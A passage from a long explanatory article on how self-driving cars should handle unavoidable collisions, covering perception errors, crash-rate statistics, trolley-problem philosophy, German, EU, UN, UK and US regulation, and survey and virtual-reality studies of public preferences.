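Waymo's estimate is probably still about right for the many attentive people who drive at 17 mph where the limit is 25.

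### Small errors in position and speed

Fleet statistics do not show how much an imperfect perception system contributes to a crash. In a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, Galloway tried to isolate that contribution by measuring one system's errors and feeding them into simulated collisions.

In one test, a Lincoln fitted with a driving system stood parked on a track while another car drove past in patterns common in junction crashes. The test compared the positions, headings and speeds reported by the perception system with precise satellite positioning. The median position error along one axis was about half a metre when the other car was ahead in the same lane, and 4.6 m, almost the length of a car, when the other car crossed from the side. The system relied mainly on cameras, and its errors grew when it failed to combine camera and radar data.

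Galloway ran 2,100 simulations of seven kinds of collision, both with an ideal perception system and with the measured errors. The simulated car started to brake or swerve at one of three distances, all too short for braking alone to prevent the crash, and followed one of 50 paths based on NIEON's limits.

The errors hardly changed how many paths ended in a collision or how fast the car was going when it hit. But they changed the angle of impact, which changed the estimated risk of serious injury to the simulated car's driver by up to 6.2 percentage points. In one left-turn crash, the estimated risk was 3 points higher with the ideal system. Accurate data produced an almost perfectly head-on crash, while the measured errors shifted the impact towards a corner, where the injury model predicts less harm. A car relying on the faulty data would have underestimated how severe the crash would be.

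These results are less reassuring than they look. Galloway started the evasive manoeuvre at the same moment with both perception systems so that timing would not affect the comparison. On a real road, a car that overestimates its distance from an obstacle will brake later, and that delay could easily matter more than the angle. He also used median errors, which do not reflect the largest errors. For crossing cars, the median speed error was close to zero, but a fifth of the readings were off by more than 3.6 m/s (8 mph). The simulated car always detected the other vehicle, so the study did not test missed detections, and it included no pedestrians.

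The angle result matters for a planner that has to pick the less harmful of two collisions. If ordinary position errors can throw off its injury estimates by several percentage points, it cannot reliably rank two collisions whose estimates differ by less than that.

### What low crash rates leave open

A perception system can sometimes fail to detect people and still have a low injury rate, since most failures do no harm. If one serious failure in a hundred ended in an injury, Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes could have come from 700 serious failures. The crash counts don't distinguish this from the possibility that no perception system could have prevented any of the seven.

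Very rare events are harder still, because the usual count is zero. Suppose a certain kind of crash happens at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *N* miles is

*P*(0) = e^(−*rN*)

This falls to 5% when *rN* equals −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. So if a fleet has driven *N* miles without such a crash, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N* at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

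Cruise logged five million driverless miles without hitting a child, which under the rule is consistent with a rate as high as one collision per 1.7 million miles. Cruise would have needed about 900 million miles without hitting a child to support its estimate of one per 300 million from its driving record alone.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, but Waymo had only 50 million driverless miles, so its true rate could have been as high as one fatal crash per 17 million miles. Waymo has driven much farther since, but says it still has too few miles to test whether its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

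Waymo's summary tables have a row for pedestrians but none for children, and dividing the data by age would leave very small numbers. If a tenth of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes would have involved children, and the Santa Monica girl was the only child in the seven that happened, the best estimate would be a reduction of nearly 90%, with a 95% interval from about 40% to almost 100%. In the image tests, detectors missed children more often than adults, but these fleet figures are too coarse to show whether the same difference exists on the road.

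The tables also have no category for a choice between victims, because they record what the car hit and not the other paths it evaluated. But one row does limit how often the cars could have hit the tree in the child-or-tree case. A car that swerved into a tree hard enough to set off its airbags, without touching anyone else, should appear as a single-vehicle crash with an airbag deployment. At human rates, Waymo would have had 54 of those. It had none, so by the rule of three its cars crash this way less than about once in 90 million miles. The cars may almost never face such a choice, or they may brake in their lane when they do, without steering for the tree.

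## The forced-choice collision in philosophy and law

### From a runaway tram to a mountain tunnel

Philosophers debated forced choices long before self-driving cars existed. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man. She was puzzled that most people would nevertheless be appalled at a judge who framed an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill five.

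Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022), in *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, describe the tram driver's choice as one between minimising deaths and obeying a rule against killing, which he could keep by not steering. Foot argued instead that the driver is already driving the tram, so he kills someone whichever track he takes and should kill as few people as he can. She contrasted him with a judge who could save others from rioters only by killing one man, and she held that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to rescue.

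The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, later replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but does not kill them. Most people still think he may divert the tram but may not push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it, although both acts kill one person to save five. In 2008, Thomson concluded that the bystander may not divert the tram after all.

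The difference between the driver and the bystander affects how to judge a car that brakes in its lane and hits a child. The software has been driving all along, which makes it much more like Foot's driver. If it were like the bystander, staying in the lane might count as letting the child die, which many people consider less bad than killing. Braking in the lane may still be the best policy, but it doesn't avoid the choice.

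In 2014 the ethicist Jason Millar applied the problem to a self-driving car. The car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child trips and falls in its lane. It can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar argued that an engineer who fixes the answer in advance takes a life-or-death decision away from the passenger. In an online reader poll on who should decide in this case, 44% of respondents chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the manufacturer. The weakness of Millar's argument is that the decision is also about the life of the child, who has no say in it.

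Patrick Lin, another philosopher, considered what happens when a whole fleet follows the same rule. In a version that Arfini and colleagues use, a beam falls in front of a car. The car can hit the beam and kill the passenger, swerve left and kill a motorcyclist without a helmet, or swerve right and probably kill one with a helmet. A car that minimises expected deaths goes right. If every car did so, wearing a helmet would make a rider more likely to be hit, and some riders might stop wearing one. Lin also imagined human drivers who block every lane of a bridge because they know that a car programmed to minimise deaths will swerve off it.

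Arfini and colleagues argue that simple rules that ignore consequences are not much better. A car that makes no distinction between people is in effect choosing at random. A rule that protects people who obey the law could condemn someone for a trivial, unrelated infraction. The researchers propose dividing the decision among governments, manufacturers and buyers, with each level limiting the next.

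### What the cases assume

In 2014, the transport researcher Noah Goodall published a driving case that is closer to the problems engineers face. A bus veers into the path of a self-driving car on a two-lane bridge. The car can go off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which will work only if the bus corrects its course. The table compares the assumptions behind these cases.

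| Case | Who or what is there | Outcomes | Options | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot's tram | Known exactly | Certain | Two | Steering between tracks |
| Thomson's bystander | Known exactly | Certain | Two | A switch that always works |
| Millar's tunnel | Known exactly | Certain | Two | Full steering, but braking cannot help |
| Beam and motorcyclists | Known, including the helmet | Nearly certain | Three | Full steering |
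| Goodall's bridge | Known | Partly uncertain | Three | Enough to attempt each option |

Real software has only confidence scores and predictions, but these may be nearly enough for a choice between a child and a tree. Most people agree that the car should hit the tree, at least if doing so would not seriously hurt a passenger, so the case mainly tests recognition. The test is easy because the stakes are so unequal. Suppose the planner gives a child a harm weight of 1,000 and a tree or post a weight of 1. An object that is 5% likely to be a child and otherwise a post then has an expected weight of about 51, so the car should hit the tree. The child in the cardboard robot costume, whom a detector labelled a post with 91% confidence, would be safe by this calculation. She would be in danger if the perception system passed on only the most likely label or discarded the detection altogether.

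Whether a car should hit a child or an adult is a question of values. In Lin's best-known version, the car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman. Some people would spare the girl because she has more years to lose, or because the woman has already had a long life. Others hold that both have an equal claim not to be killed, and that age is no more relevant than sex or wealth. Better sensors cannot settle that disagreement, but a planner that weighted people by age would need them to estimate strangers' ages in a fraction of a second.

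### When a car can still choose what it hits

In 2004 the roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama defined an inevitable collision state as one in which a vehicle will hit something whatever it does next. For a set of obstacles *B*, these states are

ICS(*B*) = {*s* : for every possible manoeuvre *u*, there is a time *t* at which the car touches *B*}

Here *s* includes the car's position, heading and speed, and *u* covers every sequence of steering and braking the car can physically carry out. Under this definition, a forced-choice collision between the child and the tree is one where the car's state is inevitable for the two taken together, but not for either alone. If it is inevitable for the child alone, as it was at 30 mph in the earlier example of a child 10 m away, no ranking of victims can prevent the car from hitting her.

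A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose a child is directly ahead and the car has to move *y* = 1.2 m sideways to miss her. If its maximum acceleration *a* is 7 m/s², whether braking or swerving, stopping from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). Swerving takes √(2*y*/*a*) seconds, during which the car travels *v*√(2*y*/*a*) forwards.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer clear | Range in which only steering works | Time to cross that range |
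|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 5.7 m | 5.2 m | 0.5 m | 0.05 s |
| 30 mph | 12.8 m | 7.9 m | 5.0 m | 0.37 s |
| 40 mph | 22.8 m | 10.5 m | 12.4 m | 0.69 s |

These distances are measured from when the brakes or steering take effect, after any reaction time. Below about 18 mph the range disappears, because a car that can still steer around the child can also stop. The limit is lower if she is near the edge of the car's path and a smaller swerve would miss her. Above that speed, the car faces a forced choice only if something else blocks every way around her. Driving slowly where children are likely to appear therefore removes many of the dilemmas.

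Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph is 10 m from the child, with a tree on one side and a parked lorry on the other. If it brakes, it hits her at about 14 mph. If it swerves, it misses her but hits the tree at nearly 30 mph. The choice is easy if the car is an empty robotaxi. With a passenger on board, it becomes a mild version of Millar's tunnel problem, and the planner would have to compare a probable injury to the child with a probable injury to the passenger.

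Fraichard and Asama's definition of an inevitable collision state also requires knowing how every obstacle will move. A child may freeze, run on or jump back, so a car can only estimate whether it is in such a state.

### The case against trolley problems

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, used a version of the trolley problem in 2012. Three years later he complained that journalists, regulators and academics asked him "who to kill" more than any other question. In *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (Robohub, 2015), he called such dilemmas overhyped. Most crashes follow from bad decisions by human drivers, such as speeding, texting or driving drunk, and a car that drives carefully should rarely have to choose a victim. He thought it more urgent to decide how safe the cars should be before companies may sell them, since both haste and delay will lead to deaths.

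Smith's other objection is that a car cannot determine what another driver will do, how many people are in the next vehicle or exactly how badly a collision would hurt them. An ethical rule that depends on such facts may therefore fail even if everyone accepts it.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids added in 2016 that the trolley problem describes the wrong kind of decision. In the trolley problem, one person decides on the spot, and philosophers discussing it set aside questions of blame. Engineers, companies and regulators decide together how a car will behave, months or years in advance, and some of them may have to answer for it in court. In 2018 Johannes Himmelreich argued that the question is partly political, because people who disagree about ethics still have to share the roads and need a fair way to agree on rules. He preferred to study mundane situations, such as how fast a car should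 approach a crosswalk when it has a poor view of the pavement.

Himmelreich also thought the assumptions behind trolley cases were in tension, because the car must have too little control to avoid a collision but enough to select one. Julian De Freitas and colleagues made a similar point in 2020. The calculation above suggests that a car could have this degree of control. At 30 mph, however, it passes through the relevant range in less than 0.4 seconds, and in that time the software would have to recognise the dilemma and respond to it.

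De Freitas and colleagues concluded that real dilemmas would be both rare and hard to detect. The combination is worse than either problem alone, because even rare false alarms can outnumber real dilemmas. If a car met a true forced choice once in 100 million miles and wrongly detected one once in a million miles, 100 of every 101 times it acted on a detection would be mistakes. A rule to swerve into a tree to save a child would then mostly send passengers into trees when there was no child or when braking would have been enough.

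These rates are invented, because nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how often real crashes involve such a choice. On Robohub, Smith hoped the incidents would be "remarkably rare" but gave no figure. Crash databases don't record what else a vehicle could have hit, and a driver who survives may not know.

### Why philosophers still use them

Geoff Keeling defended trolley cases in 2020 against several of these objections. A philosopher who fixes the outcomes and removes the other options is doing something similar to a physicist who ignores friction. This isolates one consideration, such as whether the number of people harmed matters, even though nobody expects the case to occur on a road. The result then has to be combined with the facts about probability that the case left out.

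This answers the complaint that the cases are unrealistic, but it doesn't show how to derive a rule about small risks from a judgment about cases where death is certain. Someone might accept that a driver should steer towards one person to save five and still deny that a car may expose one cyclist to a slightly higher risk to benefit five motorists. Goodall himself later recommended moving from trolley problems to risk management.

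The better reply is that the planner already contains a ranking. Smith proposed that a car in an emergency should follow weighted general rules: slow down, avoid humans, avoid obstacles, stay in the lane. A car that follows these rules will normally hit the tree rather than a person, and the weight on staying in the lane affects how often it will leave its lane to protect someone. Waymo's damage score for objects is another example of a ranking. A network trained by imitation also has one, even if nobody wrote it down.

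The two positions are compatible. Careful driving deserves far more engineering time than the choice of victim, because it prevents far more harm. But even if the specification omits that choice, the car's software will still affect who is hit when a collision is unavoidable.

### Ordinary driving already distributes risk

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that self-driving cars raise ethical questions before a crash becomes unavoidable. A car in the middle lane must keep some distance from the vehicles on either side. Moving left makes a collision on the left slightly more likely and one on the right slightly less likely. Braking does not help, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Someone at the company decides the car's position in the lane or lets another setting determine it. Google's engineers obtained a patent on lane positioning as early as 2014.

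Suppose an empty self-driving car travels between a car with five people on its left and a car with one person on its right, and any collision kills everyone in the car it hits. Suppose also that the chance of hitting either car halves with every extra 10 cm of distance from it.

| Position | Chance of hitting the car with five | Chance of hitting the car with one | All collisions | Expected deaths |
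|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | *p* | *p* | 2*p* | 6*p* |
| 11.6 cm to the right | 0.45*p* | 2.24*p* | 2.68*p* | 4.47*p* |

The middle position gives the fewest collisions, so an engineer who tells the car only to avoid accidents has chosen that position. Moving 11.6 cm to the right gives the fewest expected deaths, a quarter fewer than in the middle, but it causes a third more collisions and more than doubles the risk to a driver whose only disadvantage is that she is travelling alone.

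Krügel and Uhl asked people in Germany to position the car in 99 small steps and told them the middle position minimised the chance of an accident. On average, people moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer passengers. With five people on one side and one on the other, the trend amounts to a modest shift of eight or nine steps. People who imagined themselves inside the self-driving car answered similarly, although doing so raised their own risk. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a lone motorist, even though they knew a collision would kill either one.

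The survey began with a representative sample, but Krügel and Uhl kept only the 1,807 of 4,104 participants who answered both control questions correctly. The answers therefore come from the 44% who understood a fairly abstract task, and no one was in danger. Their argument about lane position does not depend on the survey. It holds for any car that passes other people, and it also applies to speed. A robotaxi that passes a row of parked vans at 25 mph instead of 15 saves its passenger a few seconds and puts most of the extra risk on anyone who might step out between the vans.

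Acting on the number of passengers would be hard because, as Smith pointed out, the car often can't count them, whereas giving cyclists and pedestrians more room only requires the car to recognise them.

### The rules in Germany and the EU

Germany was early to write down principles for unavoidable collisions. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry published 20 rules. Under these rules, a self-driving car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. In an unavoidable accident, it must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The commission also prohibited offsetting one victim against another, but added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

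The last two statements look contradictory. One way to reconcile them is to consider when the decision is made. Before anyone sets off, a policy of reducing injuries lowers nearly everyone's risk, but at the moment of the crash, following it would mean sacrificing a particular person for others. Germany's constitutional court rejected that kind of sacrifice in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner.

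Parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- It aims to avoid and reduce damage.
- If damage to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it applies no further weighting based on personal characteristics.

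Under the second condition, the car must hit the tree rather than the child, unless doing so endangers someone else's life. Under the third, it may not favor either the eight-year-old or the 80-year-old. The section does not specify what the car should do instead.

The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, contain almost the same ban. Under the current text on EUR-Lex, the system must not weight people by personal characteristics if a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable. It also must not rank protecting people outside the car below protecting those inside. This does not require the car to sacrifice its passengers, but it limits the buyer's choice that Arfini and colleagues propose, because an owner could not select a setting that always puts passengers first.

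Another clause recommends taking the vulnerability of road users into account. It most obviously applies to pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body to protect them, but applying it to age produces an odd result. In the injury model that Gamerdinger and colleagues used, a seventy-year-old is far more likely than a six-year-old to be killed or seriously injured at the same speed. A planner that used this model to minimise serious injuries would therefore steer towards the child. It would do so because her predicted risk of serious injury is lower, not because her life is given less weight. The regulation does not make clear whether such a prediction counts as weighting by a personal characteristic.

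Enforcement would also be difficult. Manufacturers must explain their control strategies to the approval authority, which makes spot checks, but a learned network may contain no explicit rule about age. The car must also log when an emergency manoeuvre starts and when it detects a collision, but it need not log the paths that the planner rejected.

The regulation suggests that one death per ten million hours of operation could be an acceptable target for overall safety, though this target does not determine who may die. At an average of 30 mph, it equals one death per 300 million miles, a slightly greater distance than Waymo's whole fleet had driven by June 2026.

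In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* removed the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for cars that park themselves, but did not change the rules on collision choice. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anyone who is in or crosses their path. The manufacturer must also declare the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the authority tests the car with an object of that size. For protecting toddlers in a car park, this requirement is probably more useful than any rule about choosing between victims.

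### The UK, the UN and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act does not rank potential victims, and it has no equivalent of the German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics.

This standard gives plenty of guidance on how to approach a school but little on what to do in the last half-second before a collision. Courts have traditionally been lenient towards a driver who makes a poor choice in a sudden emergency, because the driver has no time to deliberate. It's not obvious that a manufacturer deserves the same leniency, since its engineers had years to decide.

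The UN has adopted similar language. Its vehicle-regulation forum approved rules for driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two instruments because countries belong to different treaties. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that these instruments, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and prohibit it from modifying itself by learning on the road.

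Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30. It will bind participating countries unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A country can also decline to apply it.

The meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the drafters relied less on pass-or-fail tests than on audits, a documented argument for the system's safety, and monitoring on the road. Manufacturers therefore have some freedom to decide what a competent and careful driver would do. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance asking each manufacturer to explain how it applies the standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A company could use a reference driver model, as Waymo does with NIEON, or a description of good driving behaviour. The two methods could lead to different speeds for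 approaching a row of parked vans.

The United States has no federal rule on whom or what a self-driving car should hit. It takes part in the treaty behind the global technical regulation, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that adopting any of the regulation would require a separate domestic process. The notice requests comment on feasibility, existing standards and innovation, and does not mention the choice between collisions.

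In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can act afterwards if a defect creates an "unreasonable risk". Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, told the agency that comparing a car with a hypothetical careful driver is not enough without objective criteria. In its survey of 2,130 US adults, 79% supported a "vision test" to check that self-driving cars detect people and objects as well as a human driver. A car that repeatedly chose to hit pedestrians instead of trees would very likely face a recall, but only after someone noticed the pattern.

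### Extra caution around children

The German and EU bans on weighting people by age apply only when danger to one life or another has become unavoidable. Before then, the law often requires drivers to treat children differently. Germany's road traffic regulations oblige drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help, so as not to endanger them.

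The EU regulation requires automated cars to obey national traffic rules and to anticipate pedestrians who may be hidden from view. For automated parking, it calls for special attention to children and prams. A car that slows from 25 to 15 mph after detecting a seven-year-old on the kerb is complying with these rules. The reason for slowing is that she may run out without looking, not that her life is worth more than an adult's.

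The boundary is less clear in the situations that Krügel and Uhl describe. For example, a car is driving down a narrow street with a child on the left pavement and an adult on the right. It moves 20 cm to the right, which slightly increases the adult's risk. Any collision is still avoidable, so the ban probably does not apply, and there is good reason to give the child more room because the child's movement is less predictable. But if the adult then stumbles into the road, the shift may have determined who gets hurt.

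A developer who wants to comply therefore needs software that identifies children, uses that label to predict movement and set the speed, and ignores it when comparing unavoidable collisions. In a system with separate parts, an engineer can check which calculations use the label. In an end-to-end network, extra caution around children and a preference for sparing them could come from the same learned connections, so training the network to drive more cautiously near schools might change what it does in a forced choice. Engineers could test for such a preference by simulating the same unavoidable collision with a child and with an adult. They would have to give the software perfect detections in both runs, because otherwise a difference might only mean that it had failed to detect the child.

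## What people say they would choose, and what drivers do

The German and EU bans on weighting people by age go against what most visitors to the Moral Machine website said they wanted. The site, launched in June 2016, invited anyone to decide how a self-driving car should crash. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

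### The Moral Machine

Each scenario has two possible outcomes, and the user clicks on the one they prefer. In one example, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. A session has 13 scenarios, each with one to five characters on each side.

The researchers varied nine factors: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, high or low social status, legal or illegal crossing, passengers or pedestrians, and staying on course or swerving. Several factors change at once, so a single answer reveals little. Someone who saves the passengers in the example may care about the boy, the traffic signal or the passengers as such. Across millions of random combinations these other influences largely cancel out, and the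 effect of age, for instance, is

effect = *P*(spared if young) − *P*(spared if old)

When choosing between a younger and an older group, users saved the younger about three times in four and the older about one time in four, a difference of 49 percentage points. Their three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Users also spared a girl shown alone 15 percentage points more often than an adult shown alone. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 49-point difference, but it is a better guide to a choice between a child and an ordinary adult.

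Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which is mostly Latin American countries and territories with French influence. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A carmaker that followed local opinion would therefore need different harm weights in different countries. Across the whole sample, however, none of the nine preferences reversed when respondents were divided by age, sex, income, education, politics or religion.

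The users were volunteers who had found the website, so even a sample this large may not represent any country. They also knew exactly who everyone was and who would die, which Awad and colleagues acknowledge is technologically unrealistic. The website never included the child-or-tree case, because a person or pet died in both outcomes of every scenario.

The researchers don't argue that lawmakers should follow the results, but they say that a government that gives children no special status, as the German ethics commission recommended, will have to explain why and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

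### An option to treat people equally

Moral Machine users could not say that the car should ignore age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) put simplified versions of the questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Half had to pick a group to save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine results. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most did. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those with the third option preferred equal treatment.

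In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. They argued that fewer people would choose the third option if it were worded "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which describes the same policy. Bigman and Gray had partly tested this in a second study, in which the third option was to decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features.

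Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, found a different problem with the third option, which rules out deciding by age or sex but doesn't specify what the car should do. They offered 102 people three specific rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The table shows how support for the impartial option changed with its wording.

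| Third option | Man or woman | Child or elderly person |
|---|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide who to save and kill without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific rule (average of three) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Almost everyone wants the car to ignore sex, however the question is worded. Most people also want it to ignore age, but not when they have to accept a particular rule, and 59% of Paulo and colleagues' participants would have the car save the child. The samples differ as well as the wording, and 102 people is a small sample, but support for ignoring these traits falls in the same order in both columns.

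After their 13 decisions, 585,531 Moral Machine users were given sliders to show how much each factor should count, with the midpoint meaning indifference. Most still favoured the young. Their earlier choices had also favoured people of higher social status, but the most common slider answer was to treat people equally regardless of status. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's earlier preference, which may have pulled the answers towards it. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at sliders that users had moved, but this doesn't remove the influence of the starting point.

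A legal ban on weighting people by sex or status therefore agrees with public opinion, but a ban on weighting them by age may not. German law also doesn't specify what a car should do instead. Of the three rules Paulo and colleagues tested, staying on course was the most popular. It was chosen 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a random choice and 61% for alternating. It is also the easiest to build because the software needs no information about either person, but it kills whoever is in front of the car.

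### Approving of a car but not buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) examines whether people think a car should sacrifice its own passenger to save pedestrians. It reports six online surveys in the United States, each with between 182 and 451 participants. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, approval of the sacrifice averaged 23% when it would save only one pedestrian. That result is relevant to Millar's tunnel, although the survey did not specify that the pedestrian was a child.

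Fewer people said they would be likely to buy a car that would sacrifice them and a family member to save more people. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying one was 19, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the last survey, the median was 21 if government rules required the car to make such sacrifices and 59 if there were no such rules.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want others to ride in self-sacrificing cars but have a personal reason not to ride in one themselves. They warn that a law requiring such cars could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a self-sacrifice rule would prevent 10 more each year. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take a century to make up for the additional deaths during the delay. These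 numbers are invented, but a large imbalance is plausible because the rule would apply only in rare collisions.

The argument assumes that people will refuse the cars, but the evidence for that is weak. The survey participants had just imagined a crash that killed them or their relatives, and they were rating a product that nobody could buy. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car, and they have paid for a great many Waymo rides even though the company has not published a rule for choosing between its passengers and pedestrians. They may care less about the question than the surveys suggest, or they may not think of it.

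### When outcomes are uncertain

In the surveys described so far, participants chose between certain deaths. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, gave people probabilities instead and allowed the car to brake. In their scenario, a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a self-driving car. The car can make an emergency stop in its lane and perhaps hit the pedestrian, or swerve while braking and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement.

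In the study described in Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, a car could stay in its lane and risk hitting a pedestrian, or swerve and risk hitting a bystander. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. The chance of hitting the bystander was either 50% or unknown because the car's systems could not estimate it. Among 872 participants, more than 85% preferred the car to stay in its lane when they knew the bystander's risk, and about 70% did when they didn't. Nobody chose to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%. When both risks were 50%, participants still considered staying more acceptable.

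Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard staying in the lane as a reasonable default, not only when the risks are equal but even when it doesn't minimise expected harm. Their participants' answers changed considerably with the probabilities when both were known, but less when the bystander's risk was unknown. A planner with poorly calibrated estimates is in much the same position as participants who weren't told the bystander's risk.

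A second experiment, with 766 people, tested how the outcome of a manoeuvre affects people's judgment of it. When the car had stayed in its lane, people's views on what it should have done were the same whether or not it had hit someone. When the car had swerved, about 40% favoured swerving if there was no collision, but fewer than 20% did if there was one. A company whose cars swerve can therefore expect harsher judgment after a collision, even if the decision to swerve was just as good as in a case without one.

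The default of staying in the lane may not apply to the choice between the child and the tree. Swerving in these experiments endangered a bystander on the pavement, whom many people would consider uninvolved, while a tree has no right not to be hit. Meder and colleagues' results mostly support staying in the lane when the software cannot identify what the car would hit by swerving.

### Choosing at the wheel in virtual reality

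People may act differently when they have to steer than they say they would. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Obstacles appeared out of a wall of fog, usually one in each lane, though sometimes one lane was empty. They were objects, animals, people and groups. Participants could not brake, and had either four seconds or one second to choose a lane with the arrow keys.

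The researchers then fitted a model that gives each obstacle a single number, its value of life. The chance that a participant hits the obstacle on the left is

*P*(hit left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*X*)), where *X* = *w*(right) − *w*(left) + *b*

Here *w* is an obstacle's value, and *b* allows for a preference for one lane or for the lane the car started in. The values work like the harm weights in a planner, except that Sütfeld and colleagues estimated them from people's choices. When people had four seconds to decide, the boy's value was 2.76 and the man's was 2.12. The difference of 0.64 gives a 65.5% chance of saving the boy if *b* is zero.

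The model predicted 91.6% of the choices correctly, but many of the pairs were easy, such as a person against an object. The researchers had also excluded three participants whose choices contradicted the model's predictions in more than half of their trials, which probably raised its accuracy by a point or so.

A simpler model with one value each for an empty lane, objects, animals, single people and groups was right 91.2% of the time, so giving the boy a higher value than the man added almost nothing. Participants may still have taken age into account, but about six trials for each pair of obstacles were too few to detect a modest preference. A coarse ranking, with people above animals and animals above objects, is enough to choose between the child and the tree, and the result suggests that it covers most of what drivers would want from a planner.

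Participants with four seconds to decide also tended to stay in their lane. In the simpler model this tendency had a strength of 0.47, so they stayed about 62% of the time when the two obstacles had equal values. The tendency was not much weaker than the preference for the boy over the man, but it disappeared when participants had one second.

Time pressure mainly caused mistakes. When one lane was empty, participants hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of trials when they had four seconds and in 12% when they had one. The model's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 80.8%. A rough calculation suggests that the extra mistakes alone would have lowered it to about 83%, if they were equally common in the other trials. Most of the fall therefore probably came from people pressing the wrong key, not from a change in their values. Sütfeld and colleagues argue from this that software should decide when time is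 short. Their argument holds only if the software has recognised the obstacles correctly, and in their virtual world the identity of every obstacle was already known.

In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment with a pavement as a possible refuge and a condition in which drivers could sacrifice themselves. Participants generally spared the greater number, and the other variables had limited influence.

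Virtual reality may not bring such studies much closer to behaviour. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 10% of people reading a story chose to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, compared with up to 70% in virtual reality. But *How does the method change what we measure?* reports that, for road dilemmas, virtual reality and written surveys produced largely the same choices. With both methods, participants know that a dilemma is coming and that nobody will be hurt.

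### What drivers do in an emergency

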